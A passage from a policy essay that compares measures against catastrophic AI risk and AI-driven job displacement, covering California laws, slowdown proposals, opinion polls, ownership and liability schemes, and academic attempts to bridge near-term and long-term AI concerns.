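Most of these measures help mainly with one danger, so a government worried about both needs several laws. One legislature can deal with both subjects in a year, as California did in 2026 when it passed laws on AI audits and banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. The firing ban is weak protection against the displacement seen so far, because firms have mostly turned away beginners instead of dismissing staff. A manager could also satisfy it by approving whatever the software recommends. Anthropic also has separate proposals for the two dangers. One would require independent safety tests and let the government block or recall dangerous systems, and the other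 is meant to limit job losses and support workers.

Slower AI development comes closest to serving both priorities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers on pace, and international cooperation. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that development needed pacing. Senator Bernie Sanders went further that month, proposing a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. President Trump rejected the idea and has argued that slowing down would give China an advantage. He asked much less of the companies, announcing that technology leaders had signed what he called a "constitution" to police themselves.

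The public is more willing to slow down. In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options, 30 percent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. In the Politico poll, which asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, 48 percent chose pausing and 31 percent chose continuing. Support for a slowdown could reflect concern about either danger or both. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 think it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers.

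The details of a slowdown determine whom it helps. Amodei's proposed wait for new models applies only to their use in AI research, so an insurance company could keep automating its claims department in the meantime. A tax on replacing workers would protect some jobs without making the most capable models any safer. A long slowdown would delay both dangers, but it would also delay the growth that could pay for income support.

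Wider ownership of AI companies can work against safety. Suppose the government gave every adult a stake in these companies that paid $4,000 a year, and a proposed pause would halve the payment. A couple would lose $4,000 a year during the pause in return for a reduction in risk they couldn't observe. Many people would vote against the pause. The government could lessen this conflict by giving people shares in the whole economy instead, though the payments would then grow more slowly if AI companies took most of the profits.

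Central control of AI would make a sudden catastrophe less likely but could make gradual displacement worse. Inspectors could watch three licensed developers much more easily than three hundred, which would reduce the risk of an accident or a stolen model. But the three would have little competition, and their owners could gain much of the economic and political influence that everyone else was losing. Releasing powerful models to everybody would spread that influence more widely, but it would also give more people the means to make Joy's plague. No policy on access to these models minimizes both risks, so a government has to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other.

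In Anthropic's survey, 47 percent of respondents put holding companies legally liable for harm among their top three ways to make AI benefit humanity, more than chose any other option. Liability works well for harm that is large enough to matter to a company but small enough for the company to pay for. It is much weaker against both of Joy's dangers. A developer that caused a trillion-dollar disaster would go bankrupt long before compensating the victims, and nobody could sue after human extinction. A worker replaced by a cheaper machine usually has no claim, because neither the employer nor the developer has broken a law.

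### Proposals to end the dispute

Several researchers think the people on each side have more in common than they realise. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the division between near-term and long-term concerns a mistake. They argue that people who worry about the distant future should pay attention to present problems, because the policies and partnerships that governments and researchers form now could shape what happens later. People who work on present problems could in turn use the first group's forecasts. This is a good reason for the two groups to talk, but it doesn't help a funder choose between their projects when it can afford only one.

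Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object to the labels themselves. They argue that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate matters:

- how advanced the AI systems in question are;
- how soon their effects will appear;
- how certain those effects are;
- how extreme they are.

One of Prunkl and Whittlestone's examples is an argument between the computer scientist Oren Etzioni and Bostrom. Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's warning had never assumed it was close. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and useful it was to work on the danger now, which the survey couldn't settle.

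The four distinctions are especially useful for thinking about gradual disempowerment. Ordinary AI systems could cause it, its worst effects might take decades to appear, and it is uncertain and extreme. A researcher who sorted dangers into near-term and long-term could easily overlook it. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that the division might lead people to neglect the lasting effects of existing systems, such as injustices that become impossible to reverse. They ask researchers to state their assumptions and to learn why others have different priorities. That would clear up misunderstandings like Etzioni's, but it would not resolve the disagreement between someone who believes we owe more to the worst-off people alive today and someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

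Sætra and Danaher think a society can handle several risks at once, just as a chemical company can clean up spills while planning for the day its whole business becomes obsolete. They borrow a method that companies use, which is to place each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact and then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. In their tentative grid, extinction through runaway AI has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while bias is extremely likely but has a smaller impact.

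A grid would at least force people to say where they disagree, but a danger's position on it doesn't show how much good the next million dollars would do. Under the guidelines that Sætra and Danaher use, people also assess how much scope there is to improve control of each risk, which matters more for choosing priorities. A company also has managers who can settle an argument between two departments, but no one has that authority over displaced workers and people who fear a plague. A government that tries to settle their argument has to answer to voters who disagree.

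Sætra and Danaher admit that some critics would refuse to take part. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Other critics consider it political to put numbers on risks, because someone has to choose which risks to count, and they would see agreeing to fill in a grid as conceding too much.

In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas call for a more limited kind of agreement. They borrow the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Sætra and Danaher mention audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI as possible examples. A trade union could support audits to find unfair treatment of workers, while a safety researcher could support them to check whether a model can help make a weapon.

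Such an agreement lasts only while both sides want the same thing from the measure. Suppose auditors find that a new model is secure, obedient and useless to terrorists, but able to do half the work in an ordinary office. The union would still have good reason to want the model held back, but the safety researcher would not.
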